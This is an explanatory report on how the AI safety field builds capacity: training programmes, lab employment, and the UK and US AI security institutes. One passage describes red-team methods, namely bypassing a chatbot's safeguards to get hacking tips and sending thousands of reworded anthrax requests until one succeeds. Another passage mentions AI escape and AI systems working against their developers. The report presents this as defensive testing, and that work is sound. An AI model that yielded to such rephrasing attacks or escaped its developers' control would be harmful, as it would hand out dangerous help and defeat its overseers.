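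Readiness is easier to judge for a particular task. A useful record for investigations like the one into the imaginary model would show how many the field could run at once, how soon each could start and which resource would run out first. It would list the people who have led such an investigation before and how many newcomers each could direct. It would also list the models outsiders may examine, how early they may see them and what they may publish. Finally, it would include the computing power set aside for the work, the officials who could order a company to cooperate, and any past findings that changed a company's plans.

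A lab could test the record with a practice run in which it gives outside evaluators a staged incident and measures how long they take to reach a conclusion that its executives would act on. If the evaluators spent most of that time waiting for transcripts, the lab would need to fix its access arrangements before anyone recruited more evaluators. If the transcripts arrived on the first day and nobody was free to read them, additional skilled staff would help.

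## How researchers and policy experts are trained, and how long it takes

A good programmer can learn to do useful AI safety work in less than a year, while someone who starts as a student and ends up running a research organisation may need eight years. If everything goes well, a software engineer who decides to change career at the end of 2025 could take an introductory course in January 2026, apply to a technical bootcamp in February and finish it in June. She could then do a three-month research project with a mentor in the autumn and have a job by early 2027. Few people get through this smoothly, because the programmes reject most applicants.

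### From first contact to a first job

The time between hearing about AI risk and starting to train varies widely. Bergal asked several people in the field how they entered it. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 but did not start safety research until 2022. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, met someone at a student retreat who offered him a post teaching at a bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The teaching led to an internship, and he had a job offer by the time he graduated.

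The engineer's January course might come from BlueDot Impact, whose online courses each take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. According to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), BlueDot publishes neither a definition of an impactful role nor the number of graduates the percentage is based on. The figure can hardly mean that a quarter of all alumni now work full time on AI safety, because that would be more than 2,500 people, and BlueDot's co-founder Dewi Erwan estimates that two to three thousand people in total work full time on making AI go well.

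Of the roughly 330 people who took BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 123 (37%) were working about full time on AI safety by 2024, according to BlueDot. Eighteen of them were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot used survey answers and earlier career plans to estimate that only 20 of the rest (about 6% of all participants) would have been doing something else without the course. It believed that it had helped the other 85 find useful work sooner.

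An engineer might get technical training at ARENA, a five-week London bootcamp in machine learning for safety research. In 2026 it drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished the course. Applications opened on 24 February, and the course ended four months later, on 26 June. Participants rated their own skill at evaluations 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They guessed that learning everything alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks, about a month longer than the course. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn it at all.

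Six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs to go to when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. ARENA credits the course with two more applications that were still in progress. Eight participants had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Earlier ARENA alumni went to employers such as METR and Apollo, or to other programmes such as MATS.

The mentored project at MATS lasts 12 weeks, and some fellows get a six-month extension. ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* in Cambridge lasted 10 weeks, and Pivotal Research runs a 9-week fellowship in London that it can extend by up to six months. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 (roughly one in 18) received offers. An AI model filtered out the weakest applications and scored the rest. About 600 people then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. Weronika Żurek's *Talent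 Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rates of many research fellowships below 3%.

MATS also followed the scholars who stayed for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, made up of 33% doing independent research, 22% pursuing doctorates and only 6% working at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had found no employment. Most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. Fellows are more likely to be hired when the employer trains them. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on a project with the company's researchers, and more than 40% of the first cohort then joined the company, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

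Some people need more than one fellowship. Chris Clay compiled 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes, which Thomas-Walters calls the field's largest alumni dataset, and found that about a fifth of the alumni had done at least two. He found that 20% of ERA alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS alumni.

The policy route has similar stages but fewer published results. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, has no formal requirements, but GovAI expects the best candidates to already have graduate study, research or policy experience. GovAI also hosts visitors for a year. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among the places its alumni went that year. Catherine Brewer, another of the people Bergal asked, did fellowships at ERA and GovAI before getting a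 job in AI governance grantmaking.

### Lead times for different jobs

Nobody seems to have measured lead times by job. The rough estimates below are based on programme lengths and the careers in Bergal's essay. Each runs from the first serious training, for someone who already has a relevant degree or job.

| Job | Rough lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research engineer | 6 to 12 months | Applications, a bootcamp and a mentored project |
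| Independent researcher | 1 to 2½ years | Learning to choose problems and finish projects without close supervision |
| Research lead | 3 to 6 years | Building a record of results and learning to direct others |
| Legislative adviser | 1 to 3 years, or a few months for someone who already knows the legislature | Learning how the institution works and getting to know people there |
| Head of an institute | 2 to 8 years | Finding an agenda, funders and a first team |

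The second row relies partly on Ryan Kidd of MATS, who wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that its most important results (new organisations, leading jobs and research that shapes the field) usually come 6 to 18 months after the programme. The last row is the least certain. Hobbhahn founded Apollo in 2023, about a year after he began safety research, but he had most of a doctorate in machine learning by then. Kidd became interested in near-term AI around 2020, during a physics doctorate, and was co-leading MATS by the end of 2022. Both succeeded, and both started when the field was small and had obvious gaps. People who tried to found something and failed don't appear in Bergal's essay.

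Bergal's claim that many people do useful work within a year fits the first row of the table well, but it depends on what counts as useful, which she doesn't define. For Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, the first year after his degree was mostly preparation. He spent it on three internships and calls the first internship "kind of useless impact wise", though the year showed him that a career in AI safety was possible and ended with a job offer from Anthropic.

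Publications follow a similar pattern. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 36% of respondents from the eighth cohort had published something since the programme, compared with about 73% from the seventh. Each group had only about 30 people, who chose to answer, but the gap is consistent with papers often appearing months after a project ends. A year is therefore a fair estimate for someone who joins a project with an experienced supervisor, but too short for most people who have to choose their own project.

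A doctorate usually takes three to six years, depending on the country, so a student who starts in 2027 finishes between 2030 and 2033. She spends those years working on a problem of her own. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS in interviews that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone is independent or just works well under close supervision.

The comparison unfairly favours the short programmes, though, because many of their participants already have years of graduate study. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 held doctorates or were working towards them. A neuroscientist who retrains in five weeks shows only that someone with her background can do it. Some people also combine the two routes. Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to do MATS, and a student who does the same can leave the doctorate for good if a suitable job turns up.

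### The Coefficient Giving surveys

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023 about what had influenced their careers. The respondents included employees of AI labs, staff of technical, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The funder wanted to evaluate its grants and decide how much this kind of work was worth.

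One part of the survey asked people to list, without prompts, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career. Some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The 60% that Bergal cites is the share who named something her team was funding when answering this question in 2023. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 12% an effective altruism conference and 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

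Bergal acknowledges that her team found some respondents through the organisations it funds, and that people who knew who was asking may have thought of those organisations first. She also notes that the answers mostly concern influences from 2020 to 2022. The team funds so many of the field's groups, courses and events that almost any organised influence would count towards the 60%. The figure is therefore decent evidence that organised programmes matter to people who end up in the field, but it doesn't show whether the team chose good ones to fund.

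The survey is also weak evidence for today's training programmes. Only six respondents named MATS, which was then new, and five named the online course that later became part of BlueDot. Far more named student groups and career advice, which work more by getting people interested than by teaching skills.

Nobody surveyed a comparison group of people who had never encountered these influences. A student who joined a university group because she was already worried about AI might have entered the field without it, and she can't be certain either way. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, said in 2024 that his students were already interested when they enrolled, so he could never tell which of their later steps the course had caused.

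### The missing comparison groups

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a study comparing its participants with people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts, but nowhere else, that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Kairos, which supports university groups and a remote mentoring programme, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

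MATS publishes more data on its outcomes than most programmes, but it is still hard to tell how much difference the programme made. In a 2024 survey that 46% of alumni answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is weak evidence of an effect. Thirty percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found a way into the field on their own.

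Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got into a training programme with those who only just missed, by checking how many in each group work full time on AI safety 18 months later. Applicants near the cutoff should be about equally good, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the programme. This assumption is plausible because selection is noisy. When a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, the average barely changed, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point. He had originally rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". The programmes already have the scores, and most of the outcomes are on LinkedIn, but each cohort is small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

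Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, so some of its effect would never show up as extra people. He also argued against another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows by lottery, because top mentors would waste time on weaker fellows and the results would take too long. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses decisions the programmes have already made.

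Someone who selects participants for the bootcamp ML4Good pointed out that comparing applicants near the cutoff would leave out the best ones. He expects the best three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the very best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. Coefficient Giving may have some, since Kidd says it has investigated MATS in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results.

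Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whether a fellow took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, in which case the field gains nobody. This problem matters more for junior researchers, who are plentiful, than for the less plentiful experienced managers.

### Why mentors limit the pace

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Some will be counted twice because they do two fellowships, but there still aren't enough experienced people to supervise them all in jobs afterwards.

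The training programmes need the same experienced people. Mentors at MATS are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd calls mentors, rather than fellows, the programme's main client because strong mentors are much rarer. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in its fifth programme, and about 100 for about 120 by summer 2026. The higher ratio of mentors to fellows may mean closer supervision, or simply that busy people will each take only one fellow.

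Trainees also take years to become mentors. Suppose 100 mentors each train two people a year, and one trainee in ten becomes a mentor four years later. The 200 people trained in 2027 would then add 20 mentors in 2031. Training 400 people in 2027 would add 40 mentors, still in 2031, but would require 100 more mentors in 2027.

Experienced professionals from other fields look like a faster source of managers and policy staff, and perhaps of supervisors. But 13 such professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, told interviewers in 2026 that joining AI safety was their most complicated career change. Some employers check whether candidates know the community's vocabulary, events and programmes, which a lawyer or product manager has had no reason to learn. One candidate heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what would count. Several people told a public health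 specialist with 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for the field.

Employers have reasons to hire carefully. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trial work. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials solely to identify good candidates. These would produce less research than a fellowship, but programmes could assess four to five times as many people, including those whose CVs are hard for a safety organisation to judge.

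### Trainees who go into AI development

One criticism of the field's growth, which MATS Research called real and important in 2023, is that some trainees end up in capabilities work. The available numbers suggest that a minority do. MATS's own career data show a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of safety roles. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though he worked quickly and relied on his own judgement of each profile. MATS's 2025 alumni survey can't clarify the share because it lists 94% of respondents in one cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

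Defenders of the programmes reply that safety is the smaller field, so each new person makes more difference to it. Suppose 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. If a programme sends 500 people to each side, the capabilities group grows by 5% and the safety group by 50%, and the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If it instead sends 800 to safety and 100 to capabilities, matching MATS's 8:1 ratio, the ratio between the fields falls to about 5.6:1. Kidd guesses that a programme would break even if it produced 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, though he doesn't think a figure of ten would be crazy.

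This reply holds only if the relative size of the two fields is what matters. If extra capabilities researchers lead to dangerous systems sooner, safety researchers have less time, which could be harmful even if the ratio improves. A researcher's job title also may not show whether their work helps safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and easier to sell, and researchers disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety.

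Averages also obscure the few people who matter most. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. He wasn't sure whether to count those companies when assessing capacity building, but thought that anyone who counts them as harms should probably conclude that it has done much more harm than good.

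Bergal replied that anyone who blames this work for the labs must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Without that movement, she thinks, the world would face the same risks not much later and with less warning. She adds that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a training programme can hardly speed it up. This last point is convincing for an ordinary graduate who joins a company with thousands of employees, but weaker for the rare graduate who might start a new lab. The effect of the past work depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without those three companies, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

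Another participant in the discussion thought the overall record could plausibly be negative, but that it made more sense to judge each programme separately. He would be suspicious of programmes that mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, and would favour those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. Programmes could make this easier by publishing which lab and team their alumni joined. They would have to update this information every few years, because someone who starts on a safety team can later move to a different kind of team.

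## Learning by working inside frontier AI labs

A researcher can learn some things about frontier AI only at a company that builds it. From outside, she can train small models and test released ones, but she can't watch a full-scale training run or work for months with an unannounced model. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists the advantages as stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. An employee can also learn how the company decides to release a model, including which test results the decision-makers see, who can delay a launch, and which manager she has to persuade if a safety check would slow down a product.

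In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company in a hurry whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk. Ten employees take seriously the danger that an AI system will work against the people who built it. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little political capital, and the company will keep them only as long as that is easier than firing them. Anything they propose therefore has to use few resources and can't complicate anyone else's job. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for the AI to escape, and do alignment research. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially.

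Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, replied under Shlegeris's post that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting anyone else's workflow, since even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. He made a partial exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. He also expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power, but thought that was still enough for useful work. Another participant answered that Google's systems are more complicated than most. Anyone who had only read about labs would struggle to say who was right, because the answer depends on how each company's software and teams fit together.

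### What stays behind when someone leaves

Suppose a safety engineer works at a lab from 2027 to 2029 and then joins a government institute. She keeps her skill at finding out why a training run went wrong and her sense of which questions a lab can answer quickly. But she loses most of her influence over the lab's decisions when she leaves, because she can no longer object in meetings and her old colleagues may not be free to discuss the next model with her.

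The engineer also knows things she can't repeat. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), warns that someone who helps make an important alignment discovery at a lab may have signed a binding agreement not to take it elsewhere. What she knows could still help her ask better questions at the institute, even if she can't explain why she is asking them.

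AI labs' contracts differ in how much they restrict what current and former staff can say publicly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the terms he negotiated before joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He needs the company's approval for public writing about that work, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would consider losing the ability to write a strong reason to leave. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had a financial incentive to sign agreements not to criticise the company. According to 80,000 Hours, the agreements also stopped them from revealing that they had signed, and OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

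### Whether to take the job

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at these companies speed up AI development, leaving less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful and advises people to avoid such jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. It recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and policy, where the work may reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. After the organisation updated its advice in 2024, Koehler (2024) explained that events of the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies.

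80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

Rogero advises everyone against working at a frontier lab, even people who want to do safety research. He expects labs to use any research that makes models easier to control in their next product, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. He even expects them to use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving performance. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research can speed up AI, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall. Neither has a way to measure which effect is larger. Much of their disagreement is about whether the labs' safety research addresses the hard part of the problem, and Rogero thinks it mostly doesn't.

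Carlsmith shares much of Rogero's pessimism but joined Anthropic anyway. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. But he feels worse about a world without Anthropic, because a frontier lab can set an example for the industry and share credible evidence of danger, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks his own work there could do good even if the company did harm overall.

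Rogero judges a lab by whether it would notice that its efforts were failing and stop, and he believes every major lab fails this test. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and a reader asked him what conditions would justify doing so. Until a company commits to such conditions in advance, an applicant has to trust its leaders to recognise them.

The argument that lab jobs build skill has a similar weakness. Rogero accepted it until a colleague pointed out that the hiring bar is so high that anyone a lab hires for machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere. He adds that labs have chaotic teams, high turnover and little mentoring. These are good replies to someone who wants to learn machine learning, but they apply less to Anthropic's fellows, who are there partly to train. They also don't address the case of someone who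 wants to learn how a lab works. Carlsmith, for example, had written about alignment from a distance for years and wanted to see what it would take to put a plan into practice.

An insider might also be able to warn the public. Rogero sympathises, but expects labs to restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, some of whom already say privately that they would speak out. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, since the company can move her away from sensitive work afterwards. So she has a reason to wait for evidence that outsiders can't dismiss, and she may wait too long.

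Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objects that labs reward people for building more powerful AI. He also made this point in the debate on Bergal's essay. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post opposing safety jobs at labs, cites Habryka's worry about Anthropic's plan for alignment.

Shlegeris's scenario is the best answer to Habryka, because if a careless company is going to build powerful AI anyway, it helps to have someone there trying to make it safer. Critics replied that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little. The company might also decide that such people cause trouble and stop hiring them, or it might let AI do most of the work and run its most dangerous project with a tiny trusted group. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

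### Shares, colleagues and reputation

Lab employees usually receive part of their pay in shares, so a safety decision that hurts the company can cost them money. A reader told Carlsmith that someone who helps evaluate Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training is unsafe. Another Anthropic employee answered that he had argued internally for measures that would cost the company money without thinking about his shares. A third person pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is fair, because the employee's memory can't show whether his shares affected his judgment.

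Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. He wants to give some of the money away, but he also mentions security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He leaves open whether companies should pay safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would remove much of the conflict without making safety jobs less attractive than other jobs at the lab. The question has become more pressing since Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, because a delay that worries investors can now reduce the value of employees' shares the same day.

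Colleagues may influence people even more than money does. Some of 80,000 Hours' advisers warned that employees' views can shift just because of the people around them, so 80,000 Hours recommends having friends outside the lab and staying financially able to quit. Carlsmith had published many of his views before he joined, but he refused to promise that they would never move towards his colleagues'. Outsiders can't easily tell whether good arguments or pressure changed someone's mind, but a public record like his at least lets them see what changed.

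Safety researchers can also make a company look more careful than it is. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* accuses 80,000 Hours of giving companies the same undeserved credit through flattering descriptions on its job board. 80,000 Hours responded that it lists only roles consistent with its published advice. Carlsmith tries to limit the problem by stating publicly where he disagrees with Anthropic. This can work for a well-known writer, but few people will read an ordinary engineer's reservations.

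The remaining concern is that too many safety researchers end up in one place. Glass.ai studied four labs and found that Anthropic employs nearly a third of their safety staff. Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to this concentration. 80,000 Hours recommends companies that acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them, which also favours Anthropic. Shlegeris thinks one more person at Anthropic adds much less to the safety measures it adopts, because many people there are already trying. His reasoning favours a company with hardly any safety staff, if the newcomer can bear working there. Most of the people he knew who had left labs because the labs weren't cautious enough had found working there very unpleasant.

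### Whether insiders have changed decisions

The clearest case of staff changing a lab's decision did not strengthen oversight. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and he seemed willing to take them to Microsoft. 80,000 Hours recounts that he returned and replaced the board.

OpenAI's safety staff had much less success. In 2023 the company formed the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team had no way to enforce that promise. In spring 2024 several senior members resigned over a lack of support, reportedly because the team never got the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

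Smaller disputes have followed. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI made "meaningful clarifications and commitments" about its political activities after current employees raised concerns. That page encourages lab employees to use their influence, so its examples may be skewed toward successes. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the military to loosen limits on its use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating over terms that Anthropic had refused. The number of signatures doesn't show whether the letter affected those talks.

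The largest effort so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 28 letter in which lab employees asked the US government for ways to pace automated AI development. The letter doesn't ask for a pause, and The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signatories disagree with one another. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names.

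According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter, so it is hard to describe it as staff putting pressure on their bosses. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the wording careful and vague, which may be why so many people could sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is useful when each company is afraid to slow down alone, even if the letter changed no executive's mind.

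The employees' letter may have influenced later events, but those events could also have other causes. In a letter dated September 4 and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to coordinate their pace. They described AI systems' recent behaviour as a "warning shot", so the summer's accidents alone may have persuaded them. Amodei's legislative proposals and Anthropic's own steps towards them, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*, also came after both the employees' letter and the attack on Hugging Face.

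Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had more than 125 million views and that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what competition would lead companies to do later.

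Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But he defended the company as "trying its best". He and Coxon had similar fears but drew opposite conclusions about where they could do most good. Coxon's departure was a smaller loss to the field than the Superalignment resignations, because he had been making models more capable. In the same month Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The attack on Hugging Face and the July letter had already put pressure on the companies, so nobody can tell how much Coxon added to it.

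*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that employees organise instead of resigning one by one. It argues that any lab would negotiate if a dozen of its best researchers threatened to leave together, because so few people could replace them. US labour law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions. Unions at different companies could also agree to refuse risky work, which would attract less antitrust scrutiny than a similar deal between the companies. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees.

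The events of 2023 suggest that a threat to leave can work if enough people join it. But the people a lab most needs often have the jobs that 80,000 Hours tells safety-minded applicants to avoid, so safety staff would need capabilities researchers on their side. They would also need to act before AI can do much of those researchers' work, because after that the threat would put less pressure on the lab.

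### Moving between labs and outside bodies

People carry what they learned at labs to other organisations. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left policy research at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. 80,000 Hours presents both as examples of employees using their expertise to shape AI, though it doesn't separate what they learned at OpenAI from what they could already do. People also move into labs, as Carlsmith did when he left a grantmaker for Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published a count of moves in either direction.

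Pay makes it harder to leave a lab for government. One reader of Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year, which governments can't match. 80,000 Hours also notes that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate who still has a financial stake in her old employer. She could remove that stake by selling her shares or by donating them, as Coxon has pledged to do with his, according to Mowshowitz. But she might still feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to return to a lab later.

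Temporary moves could spread knowledge from inside labs without anyone permanently changing employer. Anthropic's fellowships already bring outsiders in for a few months, and METR and Apollo place staff inside labs. In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed time. A government official could spend six months on a lab's safety team, or a lab engineer could help the government interpret test results.

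No lab or government institute seems to have published a general scheme for such exchanges, or a common set of conflict-of-interest rules for people who move. Useful rules would cover what happens to a person's shares and how long she must wait before assessing a former employer. They would also need to exempt conversations with regulators from confidentiality. Otherwise an institute could hire someone who knows why a training run went wrong but cannot tell her new colleagues.

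## Building expertise in government institutes and independent evaluators

The UK government has probably gone further than any other in building the capacity to check frontier labs' claims about their models, and the history of its AI Security Institute gives some idea of how long that takes.

### How the UK built its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in Downing Street. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The government set up a taskforce that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and in November Sunak announced a permanent institute. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by 2026, so he gave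 up a great deal of money by selling.

The institute hired from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A former intelligence officer can often judge better than a lab engineer what a hostile state would do with a dangerous model. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and gets help from other government bodies that a private evaluator would struggle to get. DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute* describes the institute's close work with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

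Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000). According to The New York Times, many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do a "tour of duty" in government. People on such tours arrive with recent knowledge of the labs but eventually leave. If 100 specialists stay for three years on average, the institute has to hire about 33 a year to stay the same size.

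The AI Security Institute attracts staff partly with resources that money can't easily buy. On its website, it offers applicants priority access to top models and substantial computing resources. The institute has no legal right to access the models, so it depends on agreements with developers. DSIT (2026) reports that it has reached agreements with the major frontier developers, which get free testing in return. The institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

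A good test takes time to build. In one test, the red team tries to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refuses, a program sends it thousands of reworded questions until one works. Another test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The testers have to build the network, check that every step is possible, and find out how long people need, or the AI's result means little. They can then reuse the network to see whether the next model gets further. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other evaluators don't have to write their own.

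By the end of March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, about one a month since it opened. It had also published a report on trends in frontier AI and grown to over 100 technical staff. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and six days after the announcement it published findings that security experts cited widely. This speed depended on standing capacity, since a new organisation could not have hired testers, negotiated access and built a simulated network in six days. Building that capacity took almost three years, counting from the taskforce, although the institute was doing useful tests well before then.

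The institute's knowledge has also spread. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, visited government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. At home, the institute runs a £5 million fund for outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the maximum grant as £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25 projects.

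The institute still can't order a company to change or withhold a model. Companies also don't tell it how they trained their best models, so even when its testers show that a model gives dangerous help, they may be unable to find out why. Apollo's criticism of testing only finished models applies here too.

### What the institute costs

The New York Times reported that the institute had £360 million in government backing. Mint reported that it received £240 million in 2025 and also had an annual budget of about £66 million.

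DSIT gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, a total of £306 million over five years (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million that Mint mistakenly treated as money received in 2025 is the planned total for April 2026 to March 2030. The New York Times didn't explain its figure of £360 million, which may include spending from before 2025.

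In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't state over how many years. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the extra money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Without it, the institute faced a 9% cut in 2026/27 and then no increase for inflation, because DSIT had planned only to maintain current operations.

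The budget also shows that salaries aren't the main expense. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum of £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million. The rest has to cover computing, other staff, grants and overheads. The government could therefore double these specialists' pay for about another £14.5 million. Most would still earn less than they could at a lab, but more of them might stay for a second tour. Civil service pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

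### The smaller American centre

The United States created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to evaluate advanced models and lead federal work on AI safety. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials explained the change as a shift towards innovation and standards. The centre kept many of the institute's functions, and in November 2025 it published an evaluation of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

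The UK had made a similar change four months earlier. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes how ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name to reflect a focus on risks such as crime and threats to national security. But the British institute had a growing staff and a multi-year budget plan. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At recent exchange rates, the £60 million planned for the British institute is about eight times as much. If CAISI spent as much per technical employee as the British institute does, $10 million would pay for about 11 people.

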